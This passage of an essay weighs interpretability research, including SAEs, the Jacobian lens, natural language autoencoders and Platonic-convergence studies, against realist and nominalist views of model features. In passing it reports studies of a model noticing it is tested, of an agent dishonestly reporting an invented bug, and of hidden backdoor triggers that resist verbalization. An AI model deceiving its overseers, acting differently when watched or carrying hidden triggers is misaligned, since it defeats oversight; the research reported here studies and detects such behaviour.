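Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. If certain atoms tend to be active together, the activations can form a curve even when the atoms' directions are unrelated, and small groups of latents recovered such shapes for dates and colours. However, their uniqueness theorem does not cover the three hue directions in the example, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. The theorem also assumes independent directions, so it cannot show that hues have independent directions.

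If the circle is the real unit, asking which three directions exist is like asking whether a map's true axes are north and east or north-east and south-east, when either pair can locate the same places. This supports the structural view that Joshi and colleagues favour, and casts doubt on the assumption that each universal would appear as one latent in an SAE. It is still compatible with realism about universals, since Armstrong could say that the universals are the hues themselves or the relations among them.

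### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a "strategic pivot" by the company's interpretability team from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect the safety of advanced AI. The team now measures progress by results on test tasks, and it called on company and university researchers who share its goals to take the same approach. Neel Nanda, who leads the team and was one of Leask's co-authors, gave a talk on the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, in which he mentioned Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

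Google DeepMind's decision is compatible with features existing, because a laboratory can believe that models have a definite inventory of features and still conclude that cataloguing it would take too long or contribute too little to safety. The failure to find a complete inventory so far is some evidence against one, but its strength depends on how likely researchers were to find it if it exists. Suppose they had a 30 per cent chance of succeeding by now if the inventory exists, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly believing they had succeeded if it does not. Someone who began with even odds should lower the probability that it exists from 50 to about 42 per cent. A person who had expected SAEs to find it easily should become much more doubtful.

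Researchers still looking for the right units propose different solutions to the same difficulties. Peng and colleagues recommend larger SAEs with a better-chosen limit on how many latents can be active at once, while Bhalla and colleagues would replace single directions with geometric shapes.

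## Evidence from intermediate layers and from translating activations into words

The first layer of a language model holds little more than the identities of the tokens in the text, and the last layer holds the prediction of the next token. If the layers in between held only traces of the input and early versions of that prediction, the token-statistics reading would describe the whole model well. Finding "spider" in the middle layers when the prompt never mentions a spider and the next token is a number would be harder to explain on that reading. But researchers can find "spider" there only with a tool that turns activations into words, so a nominalist can ask whether the word came from the tool.

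### How the Jacobian lens works

The simplest such tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to an activation from an intermediate layer, skipping the layers in between. This works fairly well in later layers but poorly in earlier ones, which may encode the same information along different directions.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to an activation affects what the model is likely to say, now or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of such effects. Each entry gives the rate at which one number near the end of the network changes when one number in the earlier activation changes. The researchers calculated Jacobians on 1,000 passages of text and averaged them to get one table per layer:

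J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the activation at the chosen layer for token position t, and h_final(t′) is the activation at the end of the network for position t′. The average covers every pair of positions where t′ is at or after t. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by J and then applies the model's usual final step, which ranks every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the activation in the two-number example comes from a middle layer. On average, raising its first number raises both final numbers by the same amount, while raising its second number raises only the second final number. The output vectors are still (1, 1) for "bridge" and (1, 0) for "apple". The logit lens gives the activation (1, −0.5) a score of 0.5 for "bridge" and 1 for "apple". The J-lens first converts the activation to (1, 0.5), giving scores of 1.5 for "bridge" and 1 for "apple", so "bridge"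 ranks first.

The averaging matters because a direction can promote a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. Over 1,000 passages, a direction that raises the score of "bridge" by 50 in one passage and has no effect in the rest has an average effect of 0.05, while one that raises it by 2 in every passage has an average effect of 2. The lens therefore favours what Gurnee and colleagues call verbalizable states, which generally dispose the model to use a word.

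### The J-space and its share of an activation

Each token has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector. In the example, the vectors are (2, 1) for "bridge" and (1, 0) for "apple". A real model has more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of J-lens vectors can rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of points that can be reached by adding positive multiples of only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point, and the remainder lies outside the J-space.

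If the limit in the example is one vector, the J-space consists of two rays, one along (2, 1) and one along (1, 0). The point in the J-space nearest to the activation (0, 2.5) is (1, 0.5), which leaves a remainder of (−1, 2). That point has 20 per cent of the activation's squared length. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what an equal number of random directions would explain.

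About 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once, but many of them overlapped in meaning. When the model read a list of animals, words for animals not yet on the list also became active. When it read unrelated words, only about six of those words were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two at any single layer.

### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by their percentage of the model's depth. The J-lens gives different kinds of result in three bands.

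| Layers | What the J-lens shows |
|---|---|
| 0 to about 38 | Mostly noise |
| About 38 to 92 | Words for topics, tasks and intermediate results, often persisting over several tokens |
| About 92 to 100 | The next token |

In one test, the model had to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. In the last few layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word being copied. Neither the sentence nor the model's output contained the answer to the calculation.

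The boundary at layer 38 could be an artifact of the lens, which may fail to read earlier layers. To check, the researchers ran an experiment without the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit [country]", they replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between its positions for the two unmixed countries. In early layers it moved gradually as the proportions changed, but from about layer 38 it stayed near one end and then switched abruptly to the other.

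This is good evidence that processing changes about a third of the way through the model. It is weaker evidence about content, because both ends of the line correspond to tokens as well as countries, so the change could be the selection of one word.

### Reporting a concept and holding it in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the activation's strengths along the vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it answered "Rugby". On its own, this result is unsurprising because the method selects directions for their effect on the model's output.

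A better test used vectors found without the J-lens. For each concept, the researchers took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into its J-space part and the remainder, then repeated the swap with each part scaled to the same size. The J-space part contained only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance but had most of the effect on the answer. The table includes a similar test on questions that require an unstated intermediate step.

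| Test | Success with the J-space part | Success with the remainder | Remainder, with the relevant J-lens strengths held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New item enters the model's top five answers | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer to a two-step question changes to match the new concept | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The last column suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. This is strong evidence that the J-space part is a distinct cause of these answers, and that a concept's share of the variance is a poor measure of its importance.

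The model can also bring concepts into the J-space when told to. While it copied the sentence about the painting, "orange" and "lemon" appeared in its middle layers when it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits. But mentioning a concept in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the model to think about it, so much of this effect could be priming. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant made the concept much less present than only mentioning it did, which is better evidence of control.

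In another experiment, the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens. A probe for real Python code, with its J-space part removed, hardly moved, although it did move when the model read real Python code. The same word can therefore label two different states, one that responds to the instruction and one that responds to the code. A researcher who saw only "Python" in the J-lens could not tell whether the model had read Python code.

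### Silent reasoning and flexible use

The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires the model to identify the animal as a spider without naming it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, much as replacing Texas with California changed the capital in the Dallas experiment. On 50 prompts of this kind, random swaps within the same category produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

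Swapping "spider" for "ant" took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping "8" for "6", which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

To test whether different parts of the model can use the same state, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts that asked different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the matching answer first in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers at normal strength, so the evidence for a general-purpose format is good for countries but poor for numbers. The model may handle small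 numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for number words.

The token-statistics reading can explain some of these results. "Spider" often occurs near "webs", and "ant" near "six legs", so a chain of two associations could produce the spider results. The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way. For "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7", the J-lens in Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Few texts contain that exact problem, and activation patching confirmed that the intermediate values mattered at the depths where the lens showed them. This is strong evidence against an explanation based on which tokens occur together, but it doesn't settle whether the states are about numbers or about how to continue texts that contain numerals.

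### Tasks that do not need the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The swap changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence in the middle of the Spanish text.

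The separation was clearer in a character-counting task. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right column, but the J-lens showed no number for the width. When the researchers asked for the width of the same passage, numbers appeared in the J-lens and the model answered "46". Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked only for the first letter of the number, the same replacement changed the answer from "F" to "S", so the model used the number to find the letter without writing the number.

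Removing the J-space more broadly also affected some tasks much more than others. The researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while scores on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions barely changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate steps in its activations.

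### Is the J-space one thing?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious by entering this system. The researchers take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

Anthropic published replies from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark and see many parallels with the brain, including limited capacity and flexible use. They also note that the brain's workspace, in their theory, depends on specialized neurons and on signals that loop back, whereas the J-space consists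 of directions in the same units that carry everything else, and signals pass through the layers only once. In their first draft, they asked for evidence that concepts enter the J-space abruptly. Anthropic's researchers later added the experiment with mixed countries, which Dehaene and Naccache regard as a step toward such evidence.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long distinguish three claims: that a model has a set of representations it can report and reason with, that it has a unified stream of such representations, and that it has a full workspace connecting specialized modules. They find the evidence for a set strong and the evidence for a stream suggestive. In a stream, the representations would need to share mechanisms, such as a common way of entering the stream and of influencing later processing, but nobody yet knows how information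 enters the J-space.

This distinction matters for realism about features because each useful direction could be real even if "the J-space" were only a convenient name for the set. Gurnee and colleagues found that the network's multi-layer perceptrons amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, which suggests that the vectors share a common role. Butlin and colleagues reply that a method based on effects on output would be expected to find influential directions even if each worked in a different way.

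They also distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", the model's actual workspace if it has one. The vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", but the W-space might have a single representation of dogs, another for sheepdogs, and perhaps others for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. The J-space would then resemble part of the W-space without matching its units. A third commentator, Neel Nanda, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, so those findings are not peculiar to Claude.

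Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a revised version of the lens called the J++ lens. The original gives every token position equal weight, although some contribute very noisy gradients. The new version groups similar activations, calculates a separate Jacobian for each group and learns how to weight the groups. In practice, this weighting mostly discards the bad groups. The new version also filters out spurious words. It still uses one table per layer, and it more reliably finds the intermediate concepts in the researchers' tests. Some of what the first lens showed was therefore noise from the method. The revision does not address the concern about vocabulary, because the new lens still produces a ranked list of tokens.

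### Natural language autoencoders

A second tool describes activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer, V, receives an activation and writes a description. The reconstructor, R, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average squared error:

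average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The reconstructor is trained directly to reduce its error. The verbalizer is trained by sampling several descriptions of the same activation and making the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. The researchers measured quality by the fraction of variance explained. A score of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means they are perfect. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

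The two copies could have developed a private code, in which harmless phrases stood for something unrelated. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The descriptions can also help researchers find problems in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

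In another case, the system prompt contained code that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description of one activation so that even numbers were penalized, ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after steering with a random vector. The edit did not mention the answer the researchers wanted, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward instead of just promoting a word. A similar edit for the couplet about the carrot, from "rabbit" to "mouse", worked only about half the time.

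The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than names or quotations, and when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. On average, removing a true claim also harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but this pattern did not hold reliably for individual claims.

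The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as the reconstructions improved, so reconstruction quality is a poor measure of whether a particular sentence is true. Researchers can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they can't check a claim that the model suspects a test or plans to deceive someone in the same way.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, states that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". The reconstruction scores support the more limited claim that the descriptions carry much of the information in the activations. Calling what the activations encode "thoughts" also takes a position on the content question, which the scores cannot settle.

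### Whether the words come from the model or the tool

The J-lens can list only single tokens, so the word-like form of its output comes partly from the tool. If a prompt requires the model to think of photosynthesis, the lens can at best show the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for whole words by averaging activations from passages that each word would naturally continue. It found concepts about equally well whether their names took one token or four, while the J-lens became much worse with longer names. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one also changed the model's answer about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer from Russian to German. The model evidently has states it can use for concepts whose names are split into several tokens.

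Other evidence also suggests that the best units are not tokens. In the early part of the middle band, the network amplified the directions of some SAE latents even more than it amplified J-lens vectors. These were the latents whose directions loaded most heavily on a few tokens. One was a latent for the concept of a limit, which the lens decoded as "limit", "limits" and related forms in more than one language. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that their lens only partly captures the model's real workspace.

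The choice of lens also affects what the middle layers appear to contain. The tuned lens, an older method, learns to predict the model's final output from each layer. On a question with the answer "red" and the unstated intermediate step "Mars", it showed "red" from layer 38 onwards. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". Someone who used only the tuned lens might conclude that the middle layers contain only early predictions of the output. On such questions, removing the J-lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's, which is a reason to prefer the J-lens.

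With natural language autoencoders, even more of the result comes from the tool. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries written by another Claude model, which was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. Without this preparation, some early runs drifted into garbled text while their reconstructions continued to improve. The verbalizer therefore writes readable English largely because of this initial training, not because the activations require it.

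The verbalizer's descriptions can also include information from its own weights. One test used a version of Claude trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of flaws in AI training. The autoencoder sometimes named the study, although the texts used to train the autoencoder did not include those documents. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of that version of Claude, so its weights already contained information about the study. The name might have been encoded in the activation, or the verbalizer might have added it because the activation encoded something related.

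Other results suggest that the link with words is not entirely an artifact. The J-space part of a concept vector affected answers far more than a remainder of the same size. Some attention heads also copied J-lens vectors between token positions unusually strongly and faithfully. When the researchers rotated the whole set of vectors, which preserves the angles between them but breaks their connection with tokens, they found no comparable group of heads. Switching off the original group reduced the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54 to 9 per cent. The model therefore seems to process directions related to words differently from other directions, even if single tokens are the wrong units.

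Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this happens because a language model can act only by producing tokens, so it is convenient to keep intermediate results in a form close to words. They predict that models that generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. Testing this would require a lens based on effects on images, since the present one could show a visual state only through words associated with it.

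### States as dispositions to use words

A metalinguistic nominalist may welcome the J-lens because, by definition, a high reading for "spider" means that the activation tends to make the model say "spider", now or later. Sellars's dot quotation could again apply to the activation. It would count as a ·spider· because it leads the model to give the right number of legs, and swapping it for an ·ant· changes that number.

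Training experiments support a close connection between what a model would say and how it acts. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 partly completed tasks, but only on what it should say if someone interrupted to ask it to reflect on its principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on cases in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words such as "ethical" and "truth" became more prominent in the J-space, and removing 176 vectors for such words raised the score to 0.22. On a second honesty test, removing them reversed a smaller share of the improvement.

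A state can be a disposition to use a word and still be real. Something in the model has to produce the disposition, and the swaps show that researchers can locate and change at least part of whatever produces it. The dispositional reading is therefore compatible with a realist answer to the vehicle question. It also gives no special support to metalinguistic nominalism, since a realist could add that the disposition is a universal that many activations share.

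The reading also requires distinguishing between kinds of disposition. After the swap from Spanish to French, the model was disposed to call the passage French but was still disposed to continue it in Spanish. Both dispositions concern the use of words, but the state that controlled which language the model wrote in was different from the state that controlled what it called that language.

### Activity outside the J-space

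Most of the variance in the model's activations lies outside the J-space, and some of it clearly has effects. The best example is the line-width experiment, in which the model kept a usable character count that the J-lens did not show. The words in the J-lens are therefore not a complete list of the model's features.

Gurnee and colleagues used SAE latents to survey what lies outside the J-space. After they excluded latents that mainly promoted the next token, at most about 15 per cent of the rest aligned well with the J-space. Many of the others tracked details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation or the loop variable in code. The text-only claim may describe these states best, since a page range or the width of a line is itself a feature of text. But the co-occurrence claim still fails for them, because counting characters requires more than knowing which tokens appear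 together.

The role of the rest of a concept vector is less clear. For a typical concept, about 93 per cent of the vector's variance lay outside the J-space and had little effect on whether the model could name the concept. This part might contain knowledge that the tests did not require, or by-products of the prompt "Tell me about [concept]". The tests measured only a few kinds of answer, so they are weak evidence that it does nothing.

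Natural language autoencoders recover much more of the variance than the J-space does, but this does not show that the remainder is word-like too. A sentence can describe a state that has no word-like form, as a caption describes a photograph. A verbalizer could write that the text needs a closing bracket even if the model tracks brackets in a way unrelated to the word "bracket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that some information may be impossible to verbalize. In their example, a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other methods could detect it in the activations.

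## Evidence from comparing different models

A state found in one model could be an accident of how that model learned. An accident is less likely if models built by different teams from different data organise the same inputs in the same way, and some researchers conclude that the models have all picked up the structure of the world. Most of these studies compare the whole arrangement of each model's activations, which avoids the problem of matching one dictionary's latents with another's but cannot show that two models share any particular feature.

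### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things. Photographs and texts are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models increasingly recover the things that cast them. The paper relates this to convergent realism, the view that successive scientific theories approach the truth.

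"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on many tasks arranged images more similarly to one another than weak models did. It then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the pictures. The paper also cites experiments in which researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a simple trained connection, and the combined network still worked.

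"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that different models develop similar representations because one reality lies behind all their data. It proposes that three pressures push models towards a shared representation of that reality. Fewer representations work for a model that has to perform many tasks, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

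Huh and colleagues also derive convergence for an idealised world of discrete events, in which each event has a unique picture and a unique sentence. They consider learners that distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. The dot product of such a learner's activations for two observations comes to equal the observations' pointwise mutual information plus a constant. Because pictures and sentences only relabel the events, any two events occur together exactly as often in the pictures as in the sentences. A learner trained on pictures and one trained on sentences therefore arrive at the same similarities between events.

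In practice, text and images each capture information that the other misses. A description leaves out much of what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to draw. Huh and colleagues expect such gaps to limit how closely language and vision models agree, and they found that more detailed captions raised the agreement. In their main comparison, it reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

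### Two measures of agreement

The score of 0.16 is a nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, researchers list the inputs with the closest activations in each model and calculate the proportion that the two lists share. Suppose a vision model's three closest matches for a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge are the Bay Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge and a red barn, and a language model's for the caption are the Bay Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge and Alcatraz. The overlap is then 2/3. Huh and colleagues used lists of ten and averaged over 1,024 inputs, so a score of 0.16 means that the lists had 1.6 items in common on average. Lists from unrelated models would share about 0.1 items on average.

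Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses all the pairwise similarities. For each model, researchers make a table of the dot products between every two activations and subtract averages so that each row and column sums to zero. They then calculate the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long list of numbers:

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ × ‖K_B‖)

Here K_A and K_B are the two tables. A value of 1 means that the arrangements are identical apart from rotation and overall scale.

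Nearest-neighbour overlap and CKA can give very different results. Suppose two models are given six photographs, two each of bridges, cats and violins. The first model places the bridges near −1 on a line, the cats near 0 and the violins near 1. The second swaps the cats and violins. In both models, each photograph's nearest neighbour is the other photograph of the same subject. The overlap is therefore perfect when only the nearest neighbour is counted, but the CKA is about 0.25.

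Neighbour overlap can mislead when the collection is small, because two models may choose the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. CKA can be high by chance when activations have many dimensions and there are few inputs. Unrelated inputs then lie almost at right angles, so each model's similarity table shows every input as similar only to itself, and any two such tables look alike. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this chance level. With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.10 for two models that each use 100 effective dimensions, and about 0.39 if each uses 400.

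Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so there are more chances of a high score.

### Removing agreement due to chance

Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so chance alone could make them seem to agree more. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested this in February on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They shuffled the captions so that these no longer matched the pictures, searched again for the best layers, and repeated this many times. They then took the score that shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time, c, as the new zero:

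calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c), or 0 if the observed score is below c

If a small model scores 0.5 with a c of 0.3, its calibrated score is about 0.29. A larger model that scores 0.6 with a c of 0.5 has a calibrated score of only 0.2, so calibration can reverse how two models rank.

Calibration reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because identical arrangements always have identical neighbours, but arrangements with identical neighbours can differ, as the six photographs show.

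*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) questioned how local this agreement was. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1 per cent, which may be only broadly similar to the input. When the researchers searched a collection of 15 million pictures and captions instead, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a vision model's nearest match for a car might be a car in the same pose, while a language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so a larger collection does not necessarily cause such a steep fall. Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the number of neighbours compared grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent.

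Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. Captions that leave out details explain only part of the difference. On one measure, which compares how models rank all the similarities, longer captions increased agreement at first. Agreement levelled off at caption lengths of 100 to 250 words, when it was only 51 to 58 per cent of that between two vision models.

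### Relations, distances and the effect of calibration

Neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure is the number of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models agreed significantly on this measure, and larger models generally agreed more.

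You et al. then gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. At one setting, a 10 per cent difference in length reduced a link's weight to about 0.39, and local agreement fell to 39 per cent of its original value and global agreement to 35 per cent. Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only reduce the score. It is more informative that agreement rose less with model size as the test became stricter. They conclude that models converge on relations at both scales but much less on distances.

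Shi and colleagues responded in October that the spanning tree mostly repeats the evidence from neighbours. A tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. In the example with six photographs, the trees can share three of their five links even though the models order the pairs differently, because all three links are within pairs. The remaining links in real models matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement increased with model size.

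They also argue that calibration can remove or reverse a trend. Each pair of layers has its own chance level for CKA. When researchers calibrate the best score, they subtract roughly the highest of these chance levels, even if the best-matching layers have a much lower one. If the highest chance level grows faster than the best score, larger models will seem to agree less. The table shows the correlation between CKA and language-model size in four model families.

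| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families. This is good evidence that the February result depends on the search. But calibrating each pair of layers before the search also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction, so subtracting the highest chance level may not fully explain the result.

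None of this shows that models converge globally. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA trends each rest on only three model sizes. For BLOOMZ, preparing the middle-layer activations differently changed the CKA trend from 0.70 to −1.00 and the neighbour trend from 0.84 to −0.92. So even the local trend, which had survived calibration, depends on how the activations are prepared. Shi and colleagues also argue that agreement collapses on larger collections at least partly because a fixed number of neighbours then covers shorter distances. This is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' main conclusion, since both teams find that agreement is much weaker at short distances.

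### Co-occurrence and human practice

Agreement between models on broad categories is well above chance, but "one reality" is only one explanation. *Reality and Practice* accepts the evidence of convergence but treats its Platonic interpretation as an optional addition. The measures compare only relations among activations, and Huh and colleagues' derivation ends in a statistic about which things occur together, so neither requires an ideal object behind the data. The paper offers an alternative reading, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which models converge on a system of human practice as it stands at one time. This practice connects pictures with words, and physical conditions constrain it.

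Wittgenstein thought many categories depend on family resemblance. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) gives his example of games, which have overlapping similarities but no single feature in common. Suppose one game involves rules and luck, another luck and competition, and another competition and exercise. Each shares a feature with the next, but no feature is common to all three. Two models could agree perfectly about which games are neighbours, so neighbour overlap is weak evidence that the members of a category share a universal. Armstrong could accept this, because he never thought that every predicate corresponds to a universal.

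A realist about the structure of the world can reply that the statistic in the derivation concerns events, not words. Fog often surrounds the Golden Gate Bridge whether or not anyone mentions it. If physical conditions constrain practice, they may also explain why some practices work better than others. This reply is a good defence of patterns that exist independently of what people say, but it does not support Plato's Forms. Huh and colleagues suggest that the "platonic reality" could just be the joint distribution of observations.

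### Agreement and content

Even when two models agree, it can also be unclear what their states are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes this point with the disjunction problem, Fodor's question of how a state can be about zebras if painted mules also trigger it. Measures of agreement record which inputs a model treats alike but don't separate correct responses from errors, so shared mistakes would increase the measured agreement.

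The realist's best answer is that comparing models trained on different kinds of data narrows down what their internal states could represent. A vision model's state might be about patterns of light, and a language model's about patterns of words, but neither possibility explains why both models group dogs together. Dogs are an obvious common cause, but people's idea of a dog is another, because it influences both the photographs they take and the captions they write.

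As a remedy, Landau and Keren recommend studying what the activations do, by comparing models on particular tasks and using interpretability to find which later parts of a model use a state. They also cite Gröger and colleagues' calibration as a sign that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. This evidence is less convincing, because calibration removes agreement between models that is due to chance. If mules regularly triggered the same state as zebras, the resulting agreement would remain after calibration.

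### Data from human experience

In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) accept that models share a structure and attribute it to human experience, because things that people experience together appear together in their texts, pictures and recordings. This explanation also covers cases where there is nothing real for the models to represent. English and Portuguese models both place their words for "dragon" near their words for "serpent" and "monster", and a model trained on images would place pictures of dragons near pictures of the same things.

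Even words for real things may not describe fundamental features of the world. For example, a bowl of room-temperature water feels cool to a hand that has been in warm water and warm to one that has been in cold water. Ramidi and Scharp also argue that everyday categories might look as artificial as Goodman's "grue" if defined in fundamental terms.

The data are selective too. Cameras capture the light that people can see, recording equipment is designed for human hearing, and people choose what to photograph and describe. The test inputs also matter. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the data it receives, and that researchers do not agree on which "Platonic object" the models approach.

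Realists can accept all of this and still hold that the shared patterns are real. Dragon stories are part of the world, so an accurate model of the world would put dragons near serpents. A camera that records only visible light misses much about a bridge but still captures its real shape. Ramidi and Scharp's argument is strong against the claim that models have found the fundamental structure of reality, but weaker against the claim that models have found real patterns at a human scale, because Ramidi and Scharp themselves trace patterns in the data back, through experience, to patterns in things.

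The selection of models is a more serious problem for predictions about other minds. Models that learn from photographs and texts made by people may agree with one another and still differ greatly from a system trained on protein structures or the movements of galaxies. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks well, and acknowledge that specialised systems might not converge.

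### The natural abstraction hypothesis

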